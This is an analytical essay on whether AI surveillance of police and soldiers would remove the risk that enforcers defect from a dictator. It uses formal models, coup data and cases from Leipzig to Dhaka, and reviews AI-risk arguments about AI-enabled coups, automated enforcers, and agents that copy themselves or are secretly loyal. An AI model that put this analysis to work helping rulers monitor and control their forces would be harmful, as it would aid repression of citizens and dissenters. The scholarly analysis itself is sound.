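| Yearly chance that the regime survives, s | Premium at q = 0.05 | Premium at q = 0.5 | Premium at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 469 | 47 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 963 | 96 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 2,444 | 244 | 122 |

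Raising the detection probability from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the premium needed to keep an officer honest from 222 to 22 when the regime is secure. If officers believe the regime has only an even chance of surviving each year, the required premium rises to 244, which wipes out the saving from better detection. The ruler is most vulnerable if he has already cut the premium to save money. At a premium of 22, even a system that caught every offender would keep an officer honest only while he put the regime's chance of survival above about 91 percent a year.

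These figures assume that the danger returns every year. If the officer expects a single crisis, with an even chance of survival and no danger afterwards, the premium at q = 0.5 only doubles, from 22 to 44, which is still far below 222. A ruler therefore keeps most of the benefit of monitoring if his police think the trouble will pass, but none of it if they expect him to fall.

A ruler can also punish sooner. The threat of immediate execution can deter an officer even if he expects the regime to fall within months. But the people ordered to carry out the execution have to consider whether the regime will last, because the next government may put them on trial.

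### Each enforcer watches the others

Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model a regime's supporters and opponents at the same time. A supporter can stay loyal or desert, and he wants to end up on the winning side. Let G be how much better off he is for having stayed if the regime survives, and L how much worse off he is for having stayed if it falls. In simplified notation, he stays only if he thinks the chance of survival is greater than

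C = L/(G + L).

Suppose that the regime, if it survives, takes 100 from every deserter it catches, and that an officer who stays with a regime that falls loses 50. With a detection probability of 0.5, G is 50, and he stays if he thinks the regime has at least an even chance of surviving. With a detection probability of 0.9, G is 90, and he stays if he thinks that chance is at least about 36 percent. So monitoring makes officers somewhat more loyal in a crisis, but it has much less effect when desertion is open. If an officer fails to turn up while a crowd is storming the palace, his sergeant will notice without any AI, so the detection probability was already close to 1.

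The chance of survival depends in turn on what the officers do. In the model, the regime survives if its structural strength, plus the weighted share of supporters who stay, exceeds the share of opponents who rebel. With a structural strength of 0.1, a supporter weight of 0.5 and 40 percent of opponents rebelling, the regime needs more than 60 percent of its supporters to stay. Whether they do can depend on what they expect of each other, even if their flats and the cameras watching them stay the same. If everyone expects 90 percent to stay, staying looks safe and the regime survives, but if everyone expects half to stay, each supporter has reason to leave and the regime falls.

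Real officers are unsure how strong the regime is, so Tyson and Smith's model gives each person a private impression of its strength and a public signal. The public signal has an outsized influence because each person knows that the others have seen it too. Even well-informed insiders follow it, since they are trying to guess what badly informed people will do. A ruler therefore can't steady his supporters just by reassuring them privately, because his opponents have to hear the message too.

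This limits what the ruler can do with monitoring data. If software detects that a third of his officers are wavering, the officers still learn nothing about one another. Publishing the figure would make matters worse. He could arrest a few waverers in public, but that might either frighten the rest or show them how many others are wavering.

In this model, privileges also discourage rebellion. Opponents who see that the police are well paid expect them to stay, so some decide not to rebel, which makes it safer for the police to stay. Repression has the same effects in reverse order, first deterring opponents and thereby making it safer for the police to stay, so Tyson and Smith find that a ruler can substitute one for the other. Tyson later wrote again about the people who carry out repression in *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018), one of a series of works on how rulers and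 their agents coordinate and whether they can trust each other's promises.

Dragu and Lupu (2018), in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, apply similar reasoning to a single order to repress. When dissent is weak, an agent thinks mainly about his own punishment. When it is strong, he must also consider whether other agents will comply, and a leader who expects them to disobey is less likely to give the order. Dragu and Lupu add this "logic of expectations" to the two usual restraints on abuse, fear of sanctions and moral norms, and expect it to matter most in regimes that are partly democratic and partly autocratic.

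People who refuse orders are safer when many others refuse too. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models protesters who join one after another until there are too many to punish and the threat of punishment no longer deters anyone. The government in the model may delay repression to hide how large the protest has become, and then find that it has waited too long. The same reasoning seems to apply to officers. If software correctly identifies every officer who refuses, but the ruler's remaining loyalists can arrest only 200 people, each refuser faces certain arrest when 200 refuse and a 2 percent risk when 10,000 do.

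### What soldiers do during coups

The best evidence that soldiers think this way comes from coups. Singh's *Seizing Power* compiles 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Attempts tended to succeed when the plotters seemed to be in control and certain to win. According to Australian Outlook, Singh uses the term "making a fact" for bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarises the interviews and reports that most of the Ghanaian officers said their own politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to pick the winner, partly because they felt responsible for their men.

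The plotters of the Soviet coup of August 1991 couldn't tell whether their own troops would follow orders, even though they included the head of the KGB, the country's main security service and one of the largest surveillance organisations in the world. They had far more troops than their opponent, Boris Yeltsin, but his side spread the belief that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and called off the attack on parliament, and the coup failed.

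Critics think Singh's theory leaves out conviction. Orbach points to the plot against Hitler in July 1944, when officers wavered only until they learned that he was alive. After that, no one could believe claims that the army had joined the plot, because everyone knew how many soldiers admired him. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be winning support until the emperor personally ordered the army to put them down. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, adds a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh uses as an illustration. The plotters had the advantage in messaging, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway.

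These objections don't refute the theory, since the soldiers of 1944 were also guessing what other soldiers would do. But they suggest that a ruler whom soldiers revere can survive a bluff that would bring down another ruler. Giving soldiers privileges or monitoring them doesn't create that reverence.

### A coup or an evening in barracks

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, distinguishes between soldiers betraying a dictator by removing him in a coup and by declining to defend him against an uprising or a rebellion. Most earlier theories concentrated on the coup. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of government intact, and so have little reason to fight for the old one. A competent army becomes loyal only when the opposition is so radical that it threatens everyone at the top of the regime.

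AI monitoring might stop a security agency from plotting against a ruler, but it would not give the agency a reason to save him. This weakens the case for using monitoring to replace several rival agencies with a single capable one.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) makes an older argument that is more encouraging for rulers. A stronger outside threat can make soldiers more loyal, because if they overthrow the government, they must then defeat its enemies themselves. The two arguments agree about an enemy who would destroy the army along with the ruler, but disagree about one who would keep the generals in their posts. In that case, the generals' loyalty depends largely on what the opposition promises them.

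Plotting a coup also leaves more traces than standing aside. The plotters have to agree on a date, units and targets, and somebody has to carry the messages. A general can stand aside just by keeping his men in barracks when the ruler needs them.

### Leipzig and Dhaka

No ruler in the crises described here is known to have used AI to read his officers' messages on a large scale. But the cases can show whether rulers fell because they knew too little about their forces.

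According to Dragu and Gieczewski, the order for mass arrests that local Stasi offices ignored in October 1989 was part of "Plan X". East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, and Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, issued the order on 8 October. The plan also included a state of emergency and indefinite detention for those arrested. Dragu and Gieczewski rely on a history by the journalist John Koehler, which calls for some caution because other accounts say the Stasi prepared plans to arrest about 86,000 people but never put them into action. If Koehler is right, officers in one of the most closely inspected services in the world disobeyed the order.

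The next evening is better documented. About 70,000 people marched through the centre of Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and party militiamen. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions. Krenz promised to call back but didn't, and as the crowd kept growing, Hackenberg told the forces to pull back and protect themselves. Krenz called after the marchers had passed.

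Most of the men in Leipzig had turned up for duty, so this was hardly a mutiny. It may be a case of what Dragu and Lupu describe, where leaders don't give an order because they doubt that anyone will obey it. A simpler explanation is that the leaders chose to allow the opposition. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019) shows with a formal model that rulers sometimes permit open opposition even though they could prevent it. Either way, the Stasi already had informants throughout the city, and it's hard to see what more data would have changed, since someone still had to take responsibility for shooting.

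In Bangladesh the army refused explicitly. Student-led protests against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, began in July 2024, and at least 91 people died on 4 August, according to Reuters' *The online meet with Bangladesh's Army chief that sealed Hasina's fate* (2024). That night the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) attributes this to two serving officers. It also cites an Indian official, who said the general then told Hasina's office that his soldiers couldn't impose the lockdown. Hasina fled the next day.

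Hasina's government used both lethal force and surveillance. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2025), estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, and its investigators found that the security forces had shot the vast majority of them. Two intelligence agencies and a national centre for monitoring telecommunications passed on information, some of it from unlawful surveillance, that supported mass arrests in late July. None of this was much use against an army chief who announced his refusal. Tapping the generals' meeting might have given Hasina a few hours' warning. She had also tried the older method of relying on family ties, since the army chief was related to her by marriage.

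OHCHR reports that on 5 August the police shot and killed many of the protesters marching on Dhaka, while the army and the border guards largely stood by and let the marchers through. This difference fits Paine's argument. The army could expect to outlast Hasina, and it did, under the same general. The police had been shooting at students for weeks and had less reason to expect to fare well after her fall.

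An officer who will go to prison under the next government whatever he does has little to gain by leaving now (in Tyson and Smith's terms, his L is close to zero), so he stays even if he thinks the regime will probably fall. A ruler can exploit this by involving his enforcers in crimes early on, and the opposition can counter it by offering amnesty to those who leave.

### Nepal, Madagascar and Syria

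Nepal is a weaker test, since it was an electoral democracy and there is little sign that its government watched its soldiers closely. On 8 September 2025 police killed 19 people at protests against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day crowds set fire to the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army, which had evacuated ministers but kept its troops from confronting the crowds, took charge of the streets that night. The crisis lasted about two days, so a monitoring system that needed a week to detect a change in a unit's morale would have been too slow to warn Oli before he resigned.

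In Madagascar, soldiers coordinated in public. On 11 October 2025, after more than two weeks of protests over water and power cuts, soldiers from CAPSAT, a unit that handles the army's personnel and administration, released a video urging other soldiers to disobey orders to shoot. They then joined the protesters in the capital. The next day CAPSAT declared that all orders to the land, air and naval forces would now come from its headquarters. The unit was a small part of the armed forces and had no such authority, but its declaration was a very clear example of what Singh calls "making a fact". President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and by 14 October a CAPSAT colonel had taken power.

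In 2022, Google researchers listed Madagascar among the places where government-backed customers probably used Predator, spyware that takes over phones. Nobody has shown that Rajoelina used it on soldiers. He did not need spyware to learn what CAPSAT thought in October, because the soldiers had posted it online. He already had some reason to be wary of the unit, which had helped bring him to power in 2009.

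Syria is the strongest counterexample to the claim that watching officers keeps them loyal. Bashar al-Assad had several intelligence agencies that spied on the armed forces and on each other. When rebels attacked at the end of November 2024, they took Aleppo within days, and many soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. On 4 December Assad raised career soldiers' pay by 50%. He fled to Russia four days later. In the formula, a 50% raise offsets a fall in the regime's yearly chance of survival from 1 to only about 0.95, and by then few soldiers can have thought its chances were that good.

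The same agencies had watched the same army in 2011 and the years after. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted then, but the core of the officer corps held through more than a decade of war. By 2024, Russia was occupied in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened Assad's allies in Lebanon, inflation had reduced a soldier's pay to a few tens of dollars a month, and the rebels had promised to spare soldiers who laid down their arms. These changes lowered s, the premium and G, and raised L, without any change in how closely the agencies watched. The comparison can't show how much each change mattered.

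### Iran in January 2026

Iran may be a case in which the security forces stayed loyal. Protests over the collapse of the currency began at the end of December 2025 and spread across the country. The government shut down the internet on 8 January, and over the following days the security forces killed thousands of people. Iran's authorities acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights organisations counted considerably more. There were no reports of a large unit changing sides.

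The Islamic Republic of Iran has monitored its own forces for decades. The Revolutionary Guards and the regular army each have an "intelligence protection" organisation that looks for disloyalty, and clerics who represent the supreme leader serve alongside commanders. The forces have stayed loyal, as a defender of monitoring would predict.

It is also what Paine would predict. Many protesters wanted the whole system gone, and the Guards, who own large businesses and had shot protesters in earlier years, could not expect the next government to keep them. Many Guards also believe in the system. The internet shutdown probably helped too, because police in one city couldn't easily learn whether police in the next were still obeying. Frugé (2019), in *Repressive agent defections*, models leaders who repress partly for this reason, to distort their agents' view of how likely the leader is to fall.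 Surveillance, shared danger, belief and the blackout all favored loyalty, so the events of January 2026 can't show how much surveillance contributed.

### Plots that monitoring can break up

The argument so far is about crises that have already started. A defender of the practice can reply that monitoring prevents most crises, because it lets the ruler arrest the officers who might have coordinated them. These successes are easy to miss because a plot stopped early causes no public unrest.

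A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose ten officers need six months to prepare a coup, and surveillance has a 1 percent chance of exposing each of them in any given month. They have about a 55 percent chance of reaching the day of the coup undiscovered. If AI analysis of contacts and movements raised the monthly chance of exposure to 5 percent, they would have less than a 5 percent chance. This assumes that the risks are independent and ignores the loyal officers who would also come under suspicion. The ruler can also watch senior generals more closely than everyone else, since they are few and, according to Singh, the coups they lead succeed more often.

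Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl compared dictatorships since the Second World War and found fewer protests against regimes that had secret police. They think these agencies reduce protest by collecting intelligence and making people more afraid to mobilise. Their study concerns citizens, but officers have even more reason to be afraid, because they live among colleagues who may be reporting on them.

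According to a 2019 Reuters investigation by Angus Berwick, agreements with Cuba in 2008 led Venezuela to shift its military intelligence service from watching foreign rivals to watching its own soldiers. The service, known as the Directorate General of Military Counterintelligence (DGCIM), placed agents in barracks, compiled files on suspected troublemakers and tapped senior commanders' telephones. It arrested hundreds of soldiers, and UN investigators later documented torture in its custody.

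The loyalty of Venezuela's officers was tested on 30 April 2019, when the opposition leader Juan Guaidó appeared outside an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and announced that he was with the main units of the armed forces. He wanted officers to believe that the rising was already succeeding, so that they would join it, but hardly anyone believed him. A sympathetic officer had no safe way to find out whether others would move if he did, because his friends might be informers and his commander's phone might be tapped. The rising collapsed within a day. President Nicolás Maduro kept the army's support through several more crises, and it took a US military raid in January 2026 to remove him.

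Generals also had reasons besides DGCIM to stay loyal. Maduro had given them control of food imports, mines and parts of the oil industry, and some faced criminal charges in the United States, so they had a great deal to lose if he fell. Still, surveillance that stops officers from talking to each other disrupts the step on which Singh's theory depends, and Venezuela is good evidence that it can work for years without advanced AI. The head of SEBIN, Maduro's civilian intelligence service, whose work included finding disloyal officials, was one of the few senior men to side with Guaidó that day.

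Surveillance had more mixed results in Turkey in 2016. The intelligence service had broken into the messaging app ByLock and was identifying tens of thousands of its users, whom it regarded as followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen. The government blames Gülen's movement for the coup attempt of 15 July, so by its own account it had a list of the network and was still surprised. A tip-off from an army officer that afternoon did help. The plotters had planned to start in the middle of the night but moved while people were still awake. They seized a television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through a video call on a journalist's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

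Afterwards Turkey used the list in its mass arrests. In December 2017 prosecutors admitted that nearly 11,500 phone numbers had connected to ByLock's servers only because other software had redirected them there.

### Refusal that nobody plans

Mass refusal doesn't need this kind of preparation. Thousands of soldiers who would have obeyed on Friday can decide on Sunday to refuse, because they have all seen the same pictures and each assumes the others have reached the same conclusion. They may not have exchanged any suspicious messages before then. Software could report the refusal within minutes, but the soldiers' officers would already know about it.

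Soldiers sometimes show signs of wavering before they disobey. They may call in sick, ask their families about the protests or search for news of other units. A language model reading thousands of messages might detect the change in a unit's mood before any commander reported it, and the ruler could keep that unit in barracks and send another. The model would not have to identify individual traitors, so false accusations would be less of a problem.

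China's leaders did something similar in 1989 without AI. In May, more than two weeks before the killings of 3 and 4 June, Major General Xu Qinxian told his superiors that he would not lead his 38th Group Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. They removed him and later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went into the city under other commanders, along with troops from several other regions. The early warning about Xu was valuable because the other generals were willing to go, whereas Hasina, whose generals had all met on the same night, had no other army to send.

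## Whether AI monitoring removes a limit on rulers

Sheikh Hasina fell because the generals she depended on refused to support her. People who fear that AI will free rulers from this danger assume that the danger has restrained them. How much it has done so depends on how often enforcers have brought rulers down, and how often they have quietly spared people they were supposed to repress.

### How often enforcers bring rulers down

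*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that almost half of the leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved the military, and about two-thirds broke official rules or established conventions. Svolik's data for that period include 303 rulers who lost power unconstitutionally. Regime insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32.

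The success of an uprising also depends on enforcers. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. In a later essay, reproduced in Dawson College's *Changing Sides Doesn't Always Make for Transformation* (2017), Chenoweth writes that defections by security forces "dramatically increase" a nonviolent campaign's chances. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) reach a similar conclusion in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, where they count as defectors both soldiers who desert and those who stand by and ignore orders.

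These comparisons don't prove that defection causes success, because soldiers also defect when a movement already seems to be winning. Imagine 100 campaigns in which the soldiers' choice makes no difference. Forty are strong and succeed 80 percent of the time, and sixty are weak and succeed 20 percent of the time. Soldiers have some idea which are which, and defect in 30 of the strong campaigns and 6 of the weak ones. In that case 70 percent of the campaigns with defections succeed, compared with 29 percent of the rest, even though the defections achieved nothing. (The calculations in this section are illustrative unless a named source made them.)

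Chenoweth's explanation allows that defections can both weaken a regime and result from its weakness. In an interview with the Belfer Center, Chenoweth says that large crowds matter because they can provoke shifts in loyalty, and gives the example of the Serbian security forces in 2000, when Slobodan Milošević claimed to have won an election. AI monitoring might identify some defectors beforehand if they act out of private sympathy with the opposition. But if officers defect because the regime is losing, there may be nothing to detect until it starts to lose.

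Newer studies are more cautious. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) write in *Disaggregating Defection* that the evidence linking nonviolent campaigns to defection is "limited and mixed", partly because researchers have lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. They find that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to trigger large-scale shifts of loyalty, but only for certain types of disloyalty. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that should help separate these types. The data end in 2013, long before any ruler could have used a language model to read his officers' messages, so they can't test AI monitoring directly.

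The way a ruler organises his forces also seems to matter a great deal. The Peace Science Digest summarises a study in which the likelihood of defection in an average country fell from 76 percent with minimally specialised security forces to 14 percent with moderately specialised ones. Yet Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, finds defection more likely where rulers took a broad set of measures against coups. These findings could both be right, because a separate riot police spares the army a task it hates, whereas a ruler who also packs the officer corps with relatives and sets units against each other gives officers reasons to want him gone. Dahl suggests that this helps explain why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly.

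If digital surveillance were already weakening the limit on rulers, uprisings should be failing more often. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that they were, with the success rate of nonviolent revolutions falling from about 65 percent in the 1990s to under 34 percent after 2010. But Dahl et al. (2026) object in *Only a moment in time* that claims of a decline rest largely on descriptive patterns and smoothed trends, without enough allowance for uncertainty or other causes. Even a real decline would not show that rulers had become better at watching their enforcers, because it could also result from their improved surveillance of protesters.

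### Warnings and small mercies

Enforcers also limit rulers in ways that don't appear in a dataset of uprisings. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, an attaché at the German legation in occupied Copenhagen, told Danish politicians that the Germans were about to round up the country's Jews. About 7,000 of them escaped to Sweden. A location record would have shown Duckwitz visiting the politicians, but he had ordinary reasons to know them. He had learned the date from the head of the German administration, who some historians think wanted the warning to get out.

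Paul Grüninger, a Swiss police commander, let in Jewish refugees after Switzerland closed its border to them in 1938. He had their papers backdated to before the closure. He saved at least several hundred people and perhaps as many as 3,600, but his superiors found out, and he lost his post in 1939. Modern software would probably have exposed him sooner, because a database records when a clerk creates an entry as well as the date the clerk types.

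Refusing to take part limits a ruler less than warning a victim does, because a single warning can save someone even if every other policeman obeys. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. The commander had offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the shooting avoided it or asked to stop. The victims died anyway, because the others kept shooting.

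AI monitoring threatens such warnings more than any other part of the limit. If five people know about each arrest in advance, and each has a 2 percent chance of warning the target, about 96 out of 1,000 targets would receive a warning. If enforcers' fear of monitoring cut that chance to 0.5 percent, only about 25 would. An opposition movement might find it much harder to rebuild with 25 experienced organisers than with 96.

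Civilian officials can also show leniency. Ritter and Tertytchnaya point out in *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) that authoritarian regimes also delegate repression to local politicians, programme officers and ministry staff, who apply rules and programmes unequally instead of using violence. A licensing clerk, for example, can close a dissident's café or delay the closure for six months by losing the file. Since clerks do most of their work on computers, a ruler could probably monitor their leniency more easily than a police officer's.

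Nobody knows how often enforcers showed the kind of mercy that AI monitoring could prevent. Historians know about officials like Duckwitz and Grüninger because the people they saved survived or because the officials were caught. Enforcers who gave no warnings left no comparable stories, so a collection of rescues makes this limit on rulers look stronger than it was.

### Unobserved and indispensable

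Duckwitz and the Bangladeshi army chief had different kinds of power. Duckwitz could help because his superiors didn't see what he was doing, or chose to ignore it. The army chief announced his refusal, and it worked because Hasina had nobody to replace him with.

AI monitoring reduces the power that a ruler's agents get from acting unobserved. An ordinary policeman has little other power, since a ruler who catches him disobeying can replace him. But a ruler cannot do without a whole army or police force, so it keeps some power over him however closely he monitors it.

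In a model that Gehlbach and colleagues describe, the most powerful member of a ruling group is eliminated even though nobody has any secrets, which suggests that full visibility may do little to help a ruler. The group has four members, with power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and any coalition can eliminate the others if its combined power is greater than theirs. The strongest member can beat any two of the others but not all three, who have 12 between them, so they eliminate him. The remaining three form a stable group, because removing one of them would take the other two, and the weaker of those two would then be eliminated by the stronger. The economists who devised the model compare the strongest member to Lavrentiy Beria, who was in charge of the secret police when the other Soviet leaders removed him soon after Stalin's death.

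Indispensable people usually have to coordinate before they can use their power, so they often need to be unobserved too. Surveillance can break up a plot, as Venezuela's military counterintelligence did for years, and it can let a ruler replace officers one at a time when he couldn't replace them as a group. It does much less against officers who don't need a plot, such as generals who state their demands openly.

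### How armies gain power over rulers

*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) gives the best-developed account of indispensability. Police and security agencies usually handle everyday repression, but, as Svolik explains, they don't have the people, equipment or training to suppress an uprising of several tens of thousands, so soldiers are the last resort. A ruler who expects such an uprising has to build up the army, and the guns and privileges that let it defeat the opposition also let it threaten him.

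A simplified version of the argument shows why coups are most likely at intermediate levels of threat. Let R be the size of the threat from the population and r the strength of the army. Suppose the army defeats the threat with probability r/(r + R). A ruler who wants an 80 percent chance of winning then needs an army four times as strong as the threat. Suppose also that a coup by that army succeeds with probability r/(r + 4), and that the generals won't attempt one unless its chance of success is at least 40 percent. The last column of the table assumes that AI monitoring halves that chance.

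| Threat from the population, R | Army needed, r | Chance that a coup succeeds | Chance with AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 36 | 90% | 45% |

When the threat is small, the army is too weak to attempt a coup and the ruler can ignore its demands, which Svolik calls "perfect political control". When the threat is very large, a coup would almost certainly succeed, so the ruler concedes whatever the generals want and they don't need to attempt one. Svolik calls this "military tutelage". In between, the generals can credibly threaten a coup but might lose, and the ruler is tempted to test them by defying their demands. Both sides would prefer to avoid a coup, but each uses the risk of one as leverage, and sometimes one side pushes so far that the generals attempt it.

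Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali was close to perfect political control. He and his predecessor kept the army small and poorly equipped, and barred soldiers from joining even the ruling party. The army could not easily threaten Ben Ali, but it also had little to lose if he fell. He fled in January 2011 after protests overwhelmed his police. According to Svolik, the army's chief of staff had defied Ben Ali's order to help the police, but some later accounts dispute that the general received such an order.

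Svolik's example of tutelage is Cuba in 1936. President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill to give the army a larger role in rural schools. Fulgencio Batista, the army chief, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused.

Pakistan in the late 1990s, under an elected government, is an example of the bargaining in between. In 1998 the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, suggested a council that would give the army a permanent role in security affairs, including the economy. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had won a landslide the year before, forced him to resign. A year later, when Sharif was less popular, he tried to dismiss Karamat's successor, Pervez Musharraf, who overthrew him.

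Svolik also tested data from many countries and found that, as predicted, military intervention was most likely at intermediate levels of threat. But the threat a population poses to its ruler can't be measured directly, so the test uses economic inequality as a proxy. Communist dictatorships were unusually equal and kept unusually firm control of their armies. That control may have come from their party organisations rather than from having little to fear from the population, in which case part of the pattern has a different cause. The cases are therefore stronger evidence for the account of how armies bargain than the data are for the exact shape of the relationship between threat and intervention.

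In the simplified version, AI monitoring prevents coups at the middle level of threat, where their chance of success falls from 50 to 25 percent and the generals no longer dare to try. At the highest level, the chance falls only from 90 to 45 percent. A ruler who used to concede everything might now defy his generals, who would still think a coup worth attempting. Monitoring could therefore make coups more likely in countries where the army is strongest, at least until rulers and generals had learned how far they could push each other. This extension of Svolik's argument is untested.

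### Watching enforcers or replacing them

Writers on AI risk often discuss surveillance and automation together, although only automation makes enforcers unnecessary. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the risk of being overthrown keeps a government from doing too much harm to the group it recruits its security forces from. They expect AI to weaken this restraint by automating much of the security apparatus. They also mention surveillance, but mainly as a way to predict and stop unrest among citizens.

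The argument is convincing for automation. A drone has no relatives in the crowd, and software that follows its owner's commands doesn't take bribes or build an independent power base. The argument is weaker for human enforcers under surveillance, because they still have ties to the population. If a ruler starved the district where a policeman's parents live, software might detect his anger, but the ruler would still need him or someone like him. A ruler can weaken these ties without AI by giving policemen privileges, such as homes for their whole families in separate districts with their own shops and schools.

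Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the fullest case that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on. Even dictators currently need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could do these jobs while remaining loyal to a single person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, and a new ruler could replace even the supporters who helped him seize power. The paper stresses that such AI would need to be far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that the military or government would have to adopt it.

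The cost of robots may not protect enforcers from being replaced for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which might drop below $1 once factories produced many more of them. Running one around the clock for a year would cost about $158,000 at the first rate and less than $9,000 at the second, which is less than many policemen cost even without their housing. But a lower price won't be enough to replace a policeman until a robot can do his whole job.

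Replacement can also be partial. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 policemen and needs 60,000 of them to obey in a crisis. He loses power if more than 40 percent refuse. If machines take over the work of 30,000, he needs only 30,000 men and can stay in power even if 70 percent refuse. But if he then dismisses half the force to save money, he needs 30,000 of the remaining 50,000, and again loses power if more than 40 percent refuse. Automation weakens enforcers' collective power only if the ruler keeps more of them than he needs, or automates so much that he hardly needs any.

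Monitoring software replaces some of the people a ruler has to control. It does the work of agents who listened in on people and who could warn a target, sell a file or refuse to work. But software that reads transcripts can't disperse a crowd, so armed police and soldiers keep their leverage over the ruler.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a dictator who replaces human soldiers and officials with automated ones to need a much smaller coalition of supporters. They also argue that his values could last longer, because human supporters' loyalty can waver, whereas he could keep making fresh copies of a loyal AI system. Separately, they argue that monitoring people with AI lie detection and surveillance could give authoritarian governments greater control by identifying dissenters. They add that surveillance could expose a group plotting a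 coup, which they count as a benefit when the plotters want to concentrate power in their own hands.

The claim about lie detection is the easiest to doubt on present evidence, since the best programs still perform poorly on unfamiliar recordings. If a reliable lie detector did exist, a ruler could ask every officer each month whether he had warned anyone, which would end most plots and most secret acts of mercy. But the ruler still couldn't learn what an officer would do in a crisis if the officer didn't know himself.

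A smaller coalition is not necessarily safer for a ruler, because his security depends on who controls the machines rather than on how many people are left. In the four-member model, the strongest member is secure only when he is stronger than all the others combined. If automated soldiers raised his power from 10 to 13 while the others still had 12 between them, he could remove them all. If three different commanders controlled those soldiers instead, the ruler would have fewer allies to watch, but each could do more damage.

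Economist Bryan Caplan asked in his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) what would let a totalitarian regime last for a very long time. He thinks better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out but probably wouldn't make such regimes last longer, because past ones were already very stable while their leaders remained committed to them. In his view, those regimes ended mainly when new leaders lost that commitment, partly because the leaders could see that life was better in freer countries. He worries more about technologies that would let leaders live much longer or select loyal successors, and about a world government, which would leave no freer countries for comparison.

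If Caplan is right, AI monitoring of enforcers does not address the main weakness of the most controlled dictatorships, which is that a new leader may change the system. The Soviet Union watched its officials closely for decades, yet Mikhail Gorbachev, who changed it most, rose through the ranks to lead it. By then he had no superior to whom a security service could report him. Caplan's argument applies less well to ordinary military dictatorships, where generals remove rulers fairly often and breaking up plots could keep a ruler in office for years.

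Stephen Clare's *Risks of Stable Totalitarianism* (2024), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers resistance at home and foreign rivals as well as succession. Clare thinks advanced AI could help a regime with all three. Monitoring enforcers would mainly help suppress resistance at home. It wouldn't defeat a foreign army or choose an heir, although an AI system that governed indefinitely might remove the need for an heir.

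### Rulers who become less secure

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people mainly through fear of punishment and loyalty to the nation or the party, and an autonomous AI agent feels neither. A government can't jail the agent or force it to confess, and the agent may copy itself or move to computers in another country. Veitch adds that leaders of these states rely on economic growth to justify their rule, and that AI could leave many of their citizens without work.

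Software has no privilege premium of the kind described for the policeman, because it can't be rewarded with a flat. That is a real difficulty for a ruler who replaces enforcers with autonomous agents. But he doesn't need software to feel loyal if its makers can train it to obey, and he may not need to punish it if he can test, correct and restart it. Veitch predicts that efforts to align AI with a regime's values will fail, but doesn't demonstrate it. Forethought is more worried that such efforts will succeed, though its warning that an AI workforce could be secretly loyal to someone else supports part of Veitch's case.

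This objection matters less for monitoring. A program that reads transcripts and produces alerts doesn't need to act on its own, and human enforcers still respond to threats and rewards. The ruler would face Veitch's problem only if he let AI agents investigate and punish people without supervision. Hackers are a danger either way, because a foreign government that got into the monitoring system could make loyal officers look like traitors.

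Farrell, Newman and Wallace raise a different objection in *Spirals of Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2022). They argue that autocrats already lack honest feedback, and that AI trained on data distorted by censorship or fear can reinforce their mistakes and increase their confidence. A ruler misled this way may become more dangerous to his own people and to other countries.

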